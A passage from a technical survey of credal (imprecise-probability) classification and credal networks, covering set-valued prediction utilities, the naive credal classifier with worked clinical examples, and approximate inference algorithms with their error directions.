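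| a or b | E-admissibility | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.560 |
| a, b or c | Maximality, interval dominance | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.600 |

E-admissibility has the best answer under discounted accuracy, but both utilities favour naming all three classes, although c is never the most probable.

The same effect appears in real data. With two classes, naming both is worthwhile only if an ordinary classifier would be right less often than u(1/2), the score for naming both. On a collection of chess endgames, Zaffalon and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier was right in 59% to 65% of the cases where the credal classifier named both classes. The credal classifier scored slightly higher than the ordinary one when u(1/2) was 0.65, but would have scored slightly lower at 0.60.

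Corani and Mignatti compared three credal models that predict where Alpine marmots dig their burrows. The model that most often named a single class scored highest under u65, but the one that did so least often scored highest under u80 once the training set had more than about 60 cases. The model that used experts' knowledge never scored highest under either, which they found puzzling and explained partly by the fact that both scores count all errors equally.

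Another difficulty is that the utilities reward hedging whatever the source of the uncertainty. If a coin is known to land heads with probability 0.51, maximality gives only heads, because there is no epistemic uncertainty. That answer earns 0.51 on average, while giving both sides earns 0.65 under u65, even though the only uncertainty is the randomness of the toss.

A single distribution can also produce set-valued answers. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) uses utilities such as u65 both to choose the predicted set and to score it. For example, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the expected u65 is 0.50 for the most probable class, 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 for the top two, and 0.47 for all three, so the best answer is the top two classes. A high utility score is therefore not evidence that a system has measured its epistemic uncertainty.

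Corani and Antonucci discuss a similar mismatch with classifiers that can refuse to answer, with a fixed loss of d for refusing and 1 for an error. Such a classifier refuses whenever its highest probability is below 1 − d. A credal classifier trained on a lot of data seldom returns several classes, even for very noisy inputs, because its decision rule does not take d into account. They propose that it also refuse when the lower probability of its best class is below 1 − d. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* also separates the two kinds of caution, with one parameter for bad outcomes and another for the size of the credal set.

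### Asking users how much imprecision they want

Corani and Antonucci say that, in real applications, the utility should come from discussion with the decision-maker. In September 2026, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), proposed a practical procedure for this. They use the family of utilities

u(x) = θx + (1 − θ)x²,

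where a larger θ means more tolerance of imprecision. Discounted accuracy corresponds to θ = 1, u65 to θ = 1.6 and u80 to θ = 2.2. At θ = 3, a correct answer with two classes is worth as much as a correct answer with one, so they limit the search to values between 1 and 3.

The procedure shows the user a few real cases with the answers of two classifiers, one more cautious than the other. It selects cases that would give the two classifiers nearly equal scores if θ were in the middle of the remaining range. For the initial midpoint of 2, the ordinary classifier might be right in 80 cases out of 100, while the cautious one gives a correct single class in 65 and a correct pair in 20. Since a correct pair is worth 0.75 at θ = 2, both score 80. A user who prefers the cautious classifier must have a θ above 2, and one who prefers the other must have a θ below 2. Each answer therefore roughly halves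 the range.

Lopes de Souza and colleagues tested the procedure on six datasets with a simulated user whose θ was 1.4. Each question required 4 to 12 cases, and five questions required 32 to 42 in total, which seems manageable for an expert. They have not yet tested it with real users, whose answers may be inconsistent. After one mistaken answer, the procedure would discard the half of the range that contains the user's true θ, and it has no step for recovering that half.

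The formula also leaves out preferences that depend on more than the size of a correct set. If the true class is "car", a user may prefer a set containing "car" and two other vehicles to one containing "car" and an animal, although the second set is smaller. The formula gives every wrong answer 0, but Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out that a user may prefer a wrong set of several classes to a wrong single class, because the larger set at least signals that the prediction is unreliable. When there is no particular user to ask, the trade-off between accuracy and precision can remain adjustable. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025), for example, selects a model according to the balance an application requires.

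## The naive credal classifier and its successors

The naive credal classifier (NCC) was the first credal classifier, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It extends naive Bayes. Naive Bayes scores each class by multiplying the class's frequency in the training data by the frequency of each of the new case's feature values within that class. The method is called naive because it treats the features as independent within each class. Marco Zaffalon introduced the credal version in 1999 and showed in *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (2001) how to learn it from counts with the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM).

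### A set of naive Bayes classifiers

Suppose a clinic has records of 20 patients with flu and 10 with a cold:

| | Flu (20 patients) | Cold (10 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 18 | 2 |
| Cough | 16 | 4 |
| Rash | 0 | 1 |

A new patient has a fever and a cough but no rash. Multiplying the observed frequencies gives 20/30 × 18/20 × 16/20 × 20/20 = 0.48 for flu and 10/30 × 2/10 × 4/10 × 9/10 = 0.024 for a cold, so flu is 20 times as probable.

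The NCC adds s imaginary patients to the records and considers every way of dividing them among the classes and feature values. Each division has to be consistent, so the imaginary flu patients with a fever and those without must add up to all the imaginary flu patients. Each division is one prior, which Bayes' rule turns into one naive Bayes classifier, and the NCC is the set of all these classifiers.

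A class c′ dominates a class c″ if the ratio of their posterior probabilities is above 1 under every prior, so it is enough to find the smallest ratio. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, derive the worst case for c′. None of its imaginary patients share the new patient's feature values, while all the imaginary patients of c″ do. The only remaining unknown is x, the number of imaginary patients who belong to c″, since the other s − x belong to c′. With k features, the ratio is

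[(n(c″) + x) / (n(c′) + s − x)]^(k − 1) × the product over the features j of n(a_j, c′) / (n(a_j, c″) + x),

where n(c) is the number of training records of class c, and n(a_j, c) is the number of those that share the new patient's value of feature j. When none of the counts for c′ is zero, the ratio is a convex function of x, so a standard numerical search finds the minimum quickly.

With s = 1, the ratio of flu to a cold falls from 18.1 at x = 0 to 11.6 at x = 1, so flu dominates and the NCC returns only flu. For a patient with a cough but no fever or rash, the observed frequencies make a cold 1.8 times as probable as flu. The smallest ratio of a cold to flu is 1.19 with s = 1, so the NCC returns only a cold. With s = 2, the smallest ratio is 0.88, and the NCC returns both classes.

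### The effect of a zero count

A third patient has a fever, a cough and a rash. None of the 20 flu patients had a rash, so the product for flu contains a zero and the smallest ratio is 0. Flu therefore cannot dominate a cold or any other class, however strongly the other features support it. A cold's smallest ratio is about 0.11, so it doesn't dominate flu either, and the NCC returns both. Naive Bayes with a uniform prior gives flu a probability of 77%.

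The cause is again the most extreme priors, under which a flu patient almost never has a rash. Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani (2011), in *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier*, describe a related problem with classes that have no training records, which the NCC hardly ever rules out. They consider the NCC unnecessarily imprecise in both cases and cite a remedy that mixes each prior with a small share ε of a uniform prior. This removes the exact zeros, much like the minimum proportions that let the IDM learn from imperfect observations, but a zero count still has a large effect. With ε = 0.01, the smallest ratio for the patient with a rash rises only from 0 to about 0.007, so the other features would have to favour flu about 140 times more strongly before flu dominated.

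### Values missing for unknown reasons

Real records often have missing values. Most classifiers ignore them, which is reasonable if the values are "missing at random", meaning roughly that the chance of a value being missing doesn't depend on the value itself. This assumption fails if, for example, nurses don't take a patient's temperature when the patient obviously has no fever. Corani and Zaffalon's second version of the classifier, NCC2, lets the user declare for each feature whether its values are missing at random or for unknown reasons. It ignores missing values of the first kind. For the second kind, it considers every way of filling them in and counts one class as dominating another only if it does so under all of them.

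The least favourable completion is easy to find. To test whether c′ dominates c″, NCC2 assumes that the missing values in records of c′ all differ from the new case's value and that those in records of c″ all match it. Suppose the clinic did not record the temperatures of two flu patients who had a fever and three cold patients who did not. For the first patient, the test then uses fever counts of 16 for flu and 2 + 3 = 5 for a cold. The smallest ratio falls from 11.6 to 5.2, so flu still dominates.

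Missing values in the new case are more harmful. If the first patient's temperature is missing, NCC2 can rule out a cold only if flu dominates it both with and without a fever. Flu doesn't dominate without a fever, and a cold doesn't dominate with one, so NCC2 returns both classes.

*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) describes the output of NCC2 as the union of the answers of all the naive Bayes classifiers in the set. This description corresponds to E-admissibility, while the pairwise test uses maximality, but one rule gives a determinate answer exactly when the other does.

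### The 2008 experiments

Corani and Zaffalon tested NCC2 on 18 public datasets, with s = 1 and half of each dataset for training. They removed each feature value with a probability of 5%, and repeated this 100 times for each dataset. They then ran NCC2 once with all the gaps declared random, which was correct, and once with all of them declared unknown:

| | Declared random | Declared unknown |
|---|---|---|
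| Determinate answers | 91.1% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy of naive Bayes on those cases | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of naive Bayes on the other cases | 48.4% | 74.2% |
| Indeterminate answers that contained the true class | 84.0% | 97.9% |
| Average number of classes in indeterminate answers | 2.6 | 6.0 |

The last two rows cover only the datasets with more than two classes, which had 8.8 classes on average. Naive Bayes was right in 80.5% of all cases, but in every dataset it was less accurate on the indeterminate cases than on the determinate ones.

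NCC2 therefore finds hard cases, but returning a set of classes discards some useful information. In a dataset of *E. coli* proteins with eight classes, 92.2% of the indeterminate answers contained the true class. Since each of these answers has at least two classes, picking one of its classes at random would be right at most 46% of the time, while naive Bayes was right 66.6% of the time. A user who needs a single answer is better off keeping the ranking from naive Bayes and treating the set as a warning.

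Treating the process behind all the missing values as unknown made NCC2 too cautious. It returned more than one class in two-thirds of cases, although naive Bayes was right in about three-quarters of those. A set of six classes that includes the right one scores only 0.25 under u65. In a second experiment, whether a value was missing did depend on the value itself, and the values affected differed between the training and test data. When NCC2 treated this process as unknown, it returned a single class in 49.4% of cases, mainly because the process removed only half as many values. The accuracy of naive Bayes barely changed.

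Corani and Zaffalon also designed an extreme example in which this caution helps. The task was to predict the party of members of the US Congress from three votes. They deleted two of the votes from about a quarter of the training records, all with the same votes and party, and from about a quarter of the test records, all from the other party. Naive Bayes scored 88.2% in cross-validation on the training data but only 71.4% on the test data. NCC2 with unknown gaps gave a single answer in 55.3% of the test cases and was right in 99.2% of these. On the remaining cases, naive Bayes was right only 37.1% of the time. A user with only the training data could not have discovered the problem by testing naive Bayes. Because the example was designed to be extreme, it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

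Zero counts can also make NCC2 indecisive when values are missing. In a dataset on eucalyptus trees, 35 test cases had no value for the feature "vigour", and each of the five classes had at least one value of vigour that never occurred with it in training. For each class, NCC2 could fill the gap with a value that gave that class a zero count, so no class dominated any other and NCC2 returned all five. When Corani and Zaffalon ruled out two of the seven possible values, it returned only the correct class in 32 of the 35 cases. Such partial knowledge is often available. For example, a doctor who orders a second test only when the first is positive can usually say which results the second would not have given.

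### Whether a threshold would do as well

Naive Bayes can also abstain when its highest probability is below a threshold. If this worked equally well, the set of priors would be an unnecessary complication. With two classes, NCC2 returns both when the probability interval for one of them contains 1/2. Corani and Zaffalon point out that a threshold on naive Bayes could reproduce this behaviour if all the intervals had the same width. The widths differ, however, because the training data contain more records similar to some cases than to others. In a dataset of spam emails, NCC2 returned a single class for about 40% of the emails for which naive Bayes gave the more probable class a probability of only 50% to 55%.

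The strongest evidence comes from the 62% of cases in which naive Bayes gave its answer a probability above 90%. NCC2, with missing values treated as missing at random, was indeterminate in 1.5% of these. Naive Bayes was right in 54% of the flagged cases and 94% of the others. A 90% threshold would have accepted all the flagged answers, so NCC2 detects some unreliable answers that can't be detected this way from the stated probability.

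The practical gain is small. Out of 10,000 cases, about 6,200 would have a probability above 90%, and NCC2 would flag about 93 of these. About 43 of the flagged cases would be errors, compared with about 370 of the unflagged ones, so NCC2 would catch roughly a tenth of the errors made with a probability above 90%.

This comparison also doesn't show which method abstains better overall. That would require having both methods refuse the same share of cases, such as the 8.9% on which NCC2 was indeterminate, and comparing their accuracy on the rest. A threshold might remove more errors among the less confident cases than it misses among the confident ones. Antonucci and colleagues expect thresholds to work badly because naive Bayes treats correlated features as separate pieces of evidence, which makes its probabilities too extreme. But at a fixed refusal rate, only the order of the cases by confidence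 matters, so overconfidence is a problem only if it also puts them in the wrong order.

A credal classifier has to rank cases, not just flag them, before it can be compared with other methods at every refusal rate. *Robustness quantification* (2025) ranks them by enlarging a set of distributions around an ordinary classifier's distribution until some member gives a different answer. The set's size at that point is the prediction's robustness. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) compared robustness with the entropy of the naive Bayes output, an ordinary measure of how spread out its probabilities are. They tested both by selective prediction and averaged the accuracy over all refusal rates.

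Entropy did better in eight of their 14 comparisons, and the kind of robustness closest to the NCC did better in six. On the Portuguese part of a dataset of student results, robustness scored 0.928 and entropy 0.890. On a dataset of heart scans, robustness scored 0.892 and entropy 0.946, even though Corani and Zaffalon had used the same dataset to illustrate the advantage of NCC2. With only 67 training records, NCC2 had been indeterminate on every case that naive Bayes classified with a probability below 75%, and naive Bayes had done no better than guessing on those cases.

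Detavernier and De Bock conclude that the two measures are complementary. They combined the measures by taking a weighted average of each case's positions in the two rankings, with the weight learned from the training data. The combination beat both measures in four of the 14 comparisons and tied with the better one in four more.

These results make it doubtful that credal classifiers abstain better than a simple threshold in general, but they don't test the NCC itself. Detavernier and De Bock mix the same share of arbitrary probability into every estimate, however many records it is based on. In the NCC, that share is s/(n(c) + s). For the clinic with s = 1, it is 1/21 for flu and 1/11 for a cold. Their measure therefore leaves out the link to sample size that motivates the NCC. A direct test would rank cases by how far s must rise before the NCC's answer changes. They also report that in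 earlier tests on artificial data, robustness did better than the usual uncertainty measures when training data were scarce, which is where the NCC should help most.

### Sets of priors over models

Later credal classifiers differ mainly in which part of the model they make imprecise. Credal model averaging keeps ordinary estimates within each model and uses a set of priors over the models. In a study of marmot burrows, Corani and Mignatti averaged 64 logistic regression models, one for each subset of six features such as altitude and slope. They let the prior probability that a feature belongs in the model range from 0.05 to 0.95.

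In the simplest version, which gave every feature the same prior probability, the most probable answer depended on the prior in 2% to 8% of the map squares. Ordinary Bayesian averaging was right about 60% of the time on these squares and more than 90% of the time on the rest. The higher accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because fewer than 5% of the squares had a burrow, so always predicting "no burrow" would be right about 95% of the time. The drop to 60% still shows that the prior-dependent squares were much harder to classify.

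A set of priors can also record disagreement among experts. When Corani and Mignatti asked three experts how probable it was that slope mattered, their estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. A single prior at the midpoint, 0.5, would have hidden this disagreement.

Corani and Antonucci applied the same idea to AODE, which averages several models that relax the naive assumption by letting one feature influence all the others. They compared two ways of weighting the models on 40 datasets. One of these, Bayesian averaging, tends to put nearly all the weight on a single model. With a set of priors over the models, it returned a single class in 94% of cases. The single-prior version was right in 83% of those cases and 52% of the rest. In the remaining cases, the credal version returned 2.3 classes on average and included the true class 90% of the time.

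The second method spreads the weights more evenly. Its credal version was determinate in 99% of cases, and its ordinary version was right 82% of the time on those cases and 47% on the rest. The credal version raised u65 by less than 1% over the ordinary version in most datasets, because better averaging had left few answers that depended on the prior. It still scored significantly higher than the NCC under both u65 and u80. A set of priors over models cannot detect that the counts inside each model are too small, because both methods use a single prior there.

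### Likelihoods, trees and circuits

Antonucci and colleagues replaced the set of priors with a rule based on likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Their classifier keeps every naive Bayes model whose likelihood is at least α times the highest. Suppose a feature value occurred five times with class A and once with class B, and each class also has one record without it. For a new case with that value, A dominates B if α is above about 0.23. With a smaller α, more models remain and the classifier is more cautious. When the researchers chose α so that their classifier was determinate about as often as the NCC, the two classifiers gave nearly the same answers. For these models, how the set is constructed seems to matter less than its size. The same rule has since been applied to neural networks.

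Credal decision trees split the training data by one feature at a time and apply the IDM to the classes in each final group, so they don't need the naive assumption. Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier*, compared such a tree with the NCC and with their own variant, EP-NCC, on 34 datasets with at least three classes:

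| | NCC | EP-NCC | Credal tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinate answers | 60.4% | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy of determinate answers | 86.9% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Indeterminate answers with the true class | 87.0% | 83.9% | 90.0% |
| Average classes in indeterminate answers | 4.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Discounted accuracy | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The tree took about 70 times as long as the NCC. EP-NCC estimates how probable each class is given a feature value, rather than how probable each feature value is given a class, and uses the bounds on the class frequencies to fill in zero counts. Moral-García and colleagues conclude that EP-NCC is more informative than the NCC without much more risk of error.

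Their formula for the NCC weakens this conclusion because it assumes that a class received none of the imaginary records when estimating the class's frequency, but all of them when estimating the frequencies of the feature values. No single division of those records allows both, so their NCC is more cautious than the one in the 2008 experiments. With 100 records in the class and 50 features, the difference can lower the worst-case ratio by about 40%.

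Their main example is also unconvincing. It has 48 records of one class and two of another, and the new case has a feature value that occurred only once, in the rare class. EP-NCC returns only the common class, which they consider intuitively more coherent than returning both. But naive Bayes with a uniform prior gives the rare class a probability of 53%, so returning both seems more sensible.

All the versions of the NCC described here need categorical features, so users have to divide continuous features into ranges. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke also use a classifier that avoids this step by describing each class with a set of Gaussian distributions.

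Sum-product networks compute a joint distribution of the class and features by combining simple distributions through weighted sums and products. A credal version from 2017, mentioned by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, replaces the weights of each sum with a credal set. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) use the same structure to measure robustness in generative forests, which combine many decision trees into one joint distribution. Earlier methods could enlarge the credal set only by mixing in arbitrary probabilities, but theirs also works with sets defined by other measures of distance between distributions. On benchmark datasets, the resulting robustness scores were still related to accuracy and competitive with the earlier scores and with ordinary uncertainty measures.

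*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) connects this line of work to neural networks. Its credal classifier uses the same Dirichlet formulas as the IDM, but builds its set from the imaginary counts that several models each produce for an input, rather than from every possible division of a fixed number s. The width of the set therefore depends on how much the models' counts differ.

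## Credal networks

A Bayesian network describes many related variables with a graph and a probability table for each variable. Arrows in the graph run from each variable's parents to that variable, and its table gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A credal network has the same structure, but its tables contain credal sets instead of single distributions. The naive credal classifier is a credal network in which the class is the only parent of every feature.

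### Intervals in the tables

Suppose A is a fault in a machine and B is a warning light, with an arrow from A to B. In the Bayesian version, a fault has probability 0.3, and the light comes on with probability 0.8 if there is a fault and 0.2 if there isn't. The overall probability that the light comes on is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If it does come on, the probability of a fault is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, by Bayes' rule.

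Now let the three entries be intervals: 0.2 to 0.4 for a fault, 0.7 to 0.9 for the light if there is a fault, and 0.1 to 0.3 for the light if there isn't. Such intervals can come from experts or, through the imprecise Dirichlet model, from counts. Choosing one end of each interval gives eight Bayesian networks, and the bounds always occur at one of these:

| Bound | Fault | Light if fault | Light if no fault | Result |
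|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of the light | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Highest probability of the light | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Lowest probability of a fault, given the light | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Highest probability of a fault, given the light | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 |

The probability of the light rises with all three entries. The probability of a fault given the light rises with the first two but falls as false alarms become more common, so its bounds come from different networks than the bounds on the probability of the light. One therefore can't apply Bayes' rule directly to the intervals. The probability of a fault together with the light ranges from 0.14 to 0.36. Dividing 0.14 by 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.22 gives a range from 0.26 to more than 1, because each division combines a numerator and a denominator from different networks.

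The joint distributions of all such networks, together with their mixtures, form the strong extension of the credal network. da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos (2012), in *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities*, assume that the network's credal sets are separately specified, meaning that the choice from one set does not restrict the choice from another. da Rocha and Cozman (2013), in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, note that credal networks in the literature always specify their sets this way.

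Separate specification can discard information. Suppose the intervals summarise two experts, one of whom gave the low value for every entry and the other the high value. Their networks give fault probabilities of 0.64 and 0.67 after the light comes on, so the experts almost agree. The range from 0.37 to 0.86 comes from combining some of one expert's values with some of the other's.

### Two kinds of independence

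A missing arrow in a Bayesian network represents an independence assumption. Each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. With credal sets, independence can be defined in more than one way.

The strong extension uses strong independence, which requires ordinary independence at every extreme point of the joint credal set. In *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets*, De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues (2010) explain that this definition is justified by the view that there is one correct Bayesian network, with a known graph but unknown probabilities. They argue that this view doesn't always suit an expert's beliefs, which may themselves be imprecise.

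Under the weaker condition of epistemic irrelevance, X is irrelevant to Y if learning X leaves the credal set for Y unchanged. Y may still depend on X under individual distributions in the set. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, describes this as a relaxed form of independence that allows mild correlation.

An example in *Logical Credal Networks* (Qian, Marinescu and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the independence assumption matters. Two events X and Y each have a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. With no assumption about how they are related, the probability that exactly one of them happens can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because X and Y might happen only together, or one might happen exactly when the other doesn't. Strong independence narrows the range to 0.42 to 0.58.

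If X is only epistemically irrelevant to Y, the range is 0.3 to 0.7. The probability of Y must stay between 0.3 and 0.7 whether or not X happens, but it can be 0.3 in one case and 0.7 in the other, which makes the bounds wider than under strong independence.

It also makes the relation directional. Learning whether X happened doesn't change the interval for Y, but learning that Y happened widens the interval for X from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.16–0.84. The upper end comes from the case where X has probability 0.7 and Y has probability 0.7 if X happened and 0.3 if it didn't, which makes Y evidence for X.

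Strong independence seems the natural choice for tables learned from data if the graph is reliable. Epistemic irrelevance is safer if there may be weak links where the graph has no arrow. The machine example has no missing arrow, so both definitions give the same bounds.

### The cost of exact bounds

Checking every combination of extreme points is easy when there are only eight networks, but it soon becomes impractical as the number grows. Suppose a network has two parents and one child, each variable has four values, and each credal set has four extreme points. The child has one credal set for each of the 16 combinations of its parents' values, and each parent has one, which makes 18 sets. Choosing one extreme point from each set gives 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, possible networks.

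No known method avoids this growth in general. Da Rocha and Cozman proved that exact inference under strong independence is NP-hard even on polytrees, so a fast algorithm for every case would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. A polytree is a graph with at most one path between any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Ordinary Bayesian networks of this shape are easy to solve. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues showed in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) that the problem remains NP-hard on trees, where each node has at most one parent, if variables can have three values.

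For graphs of any shape, *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) places the problem in a still harder class, NP^PP. Roughly, solving it requires searching for the right combination of extreme points, and checking each candidate requires inference in a Bayesian network, which is itself hard on such graphs.

### Algorithms and the direction of their errors

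Approximate bounds can be inner bounds, which lie inside the exact interval, or outer bounds, which enclose it. Inner bounds are unsafe because they leave out some distributions compatible with what is known. If a machine may run only when its probability of failure is at most 0.6, an inner upper bound of 0.58 would allow it to run even if the exact upper bound were 0.66. Using outer bounds might stop a safe machine, but it would never allow one that exceeds the limit to run.

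| Algorithm | Suitable networks | Bounds under strong independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2U | Polytrees with two-valued variables | Exact |
| Variable elimination | Small networks | Exact |
| Variable elimination with k-reduction | Larger networks | Inner |
| ApproxLP | Larger networks | Inner |
| A/R+ | Polytrees | Outer |
| Message passing under epistemic irrelevance | Trees | Outer |

A credal set for a two-valued variable is an interval, so 2U can pass on everything about it with two numbers. Suppose the warning light can trigger an automatic shutdown, with probability 0.6 to 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 to 0.3 if it is off. The light's interval is 0.22 to 0.54. The lower probability of a shutdown is 0.22 × 0.6 + 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.288, and the upper probability is 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.3 = 0.57. 2U finds these bounds without checking all 32 combinations of endpoints. Loops in the graph do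 little harm if all the tables in them are precise.

Variable elimination removes variables one at a time by summing over their values. In a credal network, each step combines the extreme points of several sets and then discards any result that is a mixture of others. Da Rocha and Cozman found that discarding mixtures rarely helps in about six or more dimensions, so they keep separately specified sets apart to work in fewer dimensions.

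They also proved that for an observed variable with no relevant children, only the lower and upper probabilities of the observed value matter. If two parents and their observed child have three values each, and every credal set has five extreme points, then by my calculation the theorem cuts the number of combinations from 5¹¹, or about 49 million, to 12,800.

*CREPO* (Cabañas and Antonucci, 2021) introduced k-reduction to stop the number of extreme points from growing. It replaces the two closest extreme points with their midpoint and repeats this until only k points remain. Each midpoint is a mixture of points in the set, so the reduced set lies inside the original and gives inner bounds.

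ApproxLP fixes a distribution in every credal set but one, so that finding the best distribution in the remaining set becomes a linear programming problem. It repeats this for one set after another until changing any single distribution no longer improves the answer. The result can be wrong if an improvement requires changing two distributions at once.

For example, let X and Y be independent events, with P(X) between 0.3 and 0.7 and P(Y) between 0.1 and 0.7, and look for the highest probability that exactly one happens. A search that changes one probability at a time, starting at P(X) = 0.3 and P(Y) = 0.7, stops there with 0.58 because changing either one lowers the result. The maximum is 0.66, at P(X) = 0.7 and P(Y) = 0.1.

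A/R+ passes probability intervals between nodes even when variables have more than two values. This loses information, as it did with the hexagon around the three wildlife networks, but it can only widen the bounds. Its predecessor, A/R, also used intervals for the calculations inside each node, whereas A/R+ uses full credal sets there. In tests by da Rocha and colleagues on random networks with three-valued variables and two extreme points per set, this change reduced the average error in an upper probability from 38% to 3%.

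A branch-and-bound method combines inner and outer bounds to find exact answers. It splits the problem into parts and discards any part whose outer bound is no better than the best inner bound found so far.

De Cooman and colleagues developed the message-passing algorithm for trees under epistemic irrelevance. It runs in time linear in the number of nodes. Its bounds are exact under epistemic irrelevance but are outer bounds under strong independence, which gives a smaller credal set.

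In a chain, the calculation can work backwards. The lower probability of a shutdown is 0.6 with the light on and 0.2 with it off. If there is a fault, the least favourable probability that the light is on is 0.7, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. If there is no fault, that probability is 0.1, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The least favourable probability of a fault is 0.2, so the overall lower probability of a shutdown is 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.288.

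Each step solves a small problem at one node, and the solutions cannot conflict because epistemic irrelevance lets a node's distribution vary with everything that came before it. The answer matches 2U's because the two definitions agree when inference follows the arrows, though they can differ when inference runs against the arrows, from an observed effect to its cause.

This speed depends on the network's tree structure. Mauá and colleagues showed that it is unlikely to extend even to polytrees. De Bock gives a general method based on linear programming, but the program grows exponentially with the size of the network. He also shows how to break some large problems into smaller ones.

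### Accuracy on the CREPO benchmark

CREPO is a collection of 378 random credal networks with exact answers. The networks have at most ten nodes, and their variables have two or three values. Cabañas and Antonucci compared three approximate methods with exact variable elimination:

| Method | Root mean square error | Speed relative to exact method |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxLP | 0.0058 | 32 times |
| 10-reduction | 0.0011 | 87 times |
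| 5-reduction | 0.0045 | 147 times |

Both versions of k-reduction were faster and more accurate than ApproxLP, and all three methods had small average errors. But all three give inner bounds, and an average error doesn't show how far the worst answer was from the exact one. The networks also had to be small enough to solve exactly, so the results may not hold for the large networks where people need approximations.

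### Outer bounds from belief functions

In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) looked for a fast way to compute outer bounds. A belief function assigns probability to sets of values as well as to single values, so it might give 0.1 to "red or green" without dividing this between the two colours.

They tested the idea on chains, where exact bounds are available for comparison. In one example, someone draws a ball from an urn with uncertain proportions of four colours and then tosses a biased coin that depends on the colour. The method finds the lower probability of heads with the formula

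sum over sets V of m(V) × the product of the lower probabilities of heads for the colours in V,

where m(V) is the probability assigned to the set V. Multiplying makes the result cautious. The lower probability of heads is 0.8 for a red ball and 0.6 for a green one, so "red or green" contributes a factor of 0.48, although heads has a probability of at least 0.6 with either colour. For the whole urn, the exact lower probability of heads is 0.328. The simpler version of the method gives 0.253, and a version that optimises m for the question gives 0.286.

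Some choices of m give bounds that exclude possible values. In another example, a choice that matched all the intervals gave a lower probability of 0.54, above the exact lower probability of 0.52. Sangalli and colleagues proved that one standard choice always gives outer bounds on chains, provided the intervals are first widened where necessary.

The approximation loses precision. After one step, the simpler version's intervals were 19% wider than the exact ones for two-valued variables and 60% wider for eight-valued ones. The optimised version reduced the excess width for eight-valued variables to 32%. On long chains of five-valued variables, the intervals were about twice as wide as the exact ones.

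Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be useful unless the variables are two-valued or the optimised version is used. For two-valued variables, 2U already gives exact bounds on any polytree, so the method would be most useful on graphs with loops, where they haven't tested it.

### Logical formulas and programs

A credal network needs a complete table for each variable and a graph without cycles, but knowledge often comes in other forms. Qian and colleagues introduced logical credal networks, which accept probability bounds on any logical formula. For example, a user can state that if two people are friends, the probability that exactly one of them smokes is at most 0.2. Among three friends, this bound makes each person's smoking depend on the others', which creates a cycle. The model derives independence assumptions from the formulas and agrees with an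 ordinary Bayesian network when the formulas describe one.

Several statements can also refer to the same variable. Suppose that a has probability 0.2 to 0.3, and that b has probability 0.6 to 0.7 if a is true and 0.1 to 0.2 if a is false. The overall probability of b is then 0.2 to 0.35. If another source gives a range of 0.3 to 0.4 for b, only 0.3 to 0.35 satisfies both. The table entries then depend on each other. If a has probability 0.2, for example, both entries for b must be at their upper limits. For this reason, Qian and colleagues rule out methods such as 2U.

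"Logical Credal Networks" computes probability bounds by optimising over all joint distributions, which takes time exponential in the number of basic statements. The paper calls this exact inference, but its solver, IPOPT, guarantees only a local optimum when the independence constraints make the problem non-convex, so the computed bounds may be narrower than the true ones. The method did better than earlier ones at solving Mastermind puzzles with uncertain clues and at detecting credit card fraud. These tests scored the most probable solution, so they don't show whether the bounds were correct.

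Another approach is to write the model as a program. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents IMP, a language that combines ordinary coin flips with flips of unknown bias. In one program, a robot tries to move forward twice, and each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.6 to 0.9. The probability that both succeed is between 0.36 and 0.81.

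Each unknown bias has a name, so a programmer can state whether two unknowns are the same. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two games is played. Each game then flips a coin of unknown bias. Heads scores 10 points in one game and −10 in the other, and tails scores 0 in both. If both games use the same unknown bias, the expected score is exactly 0. If the biases may differ, it can be anything from −5 to 5. Naming the biases therefore avoids the loss of information that separate specification caused with the two experts.

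IMP offers three ways to calculate bounds. Checking both extremes of every unknown is exact, but k unknowns require 2^k calculations. Gradient search is faster but can stop too early, so it gives inner bounds. Interval arithmetic gives outer bounds in a single pass, but it ignores shared names, so it still returns −5 to 5 in the example with one unknown coin.

### Bounds on causal questions

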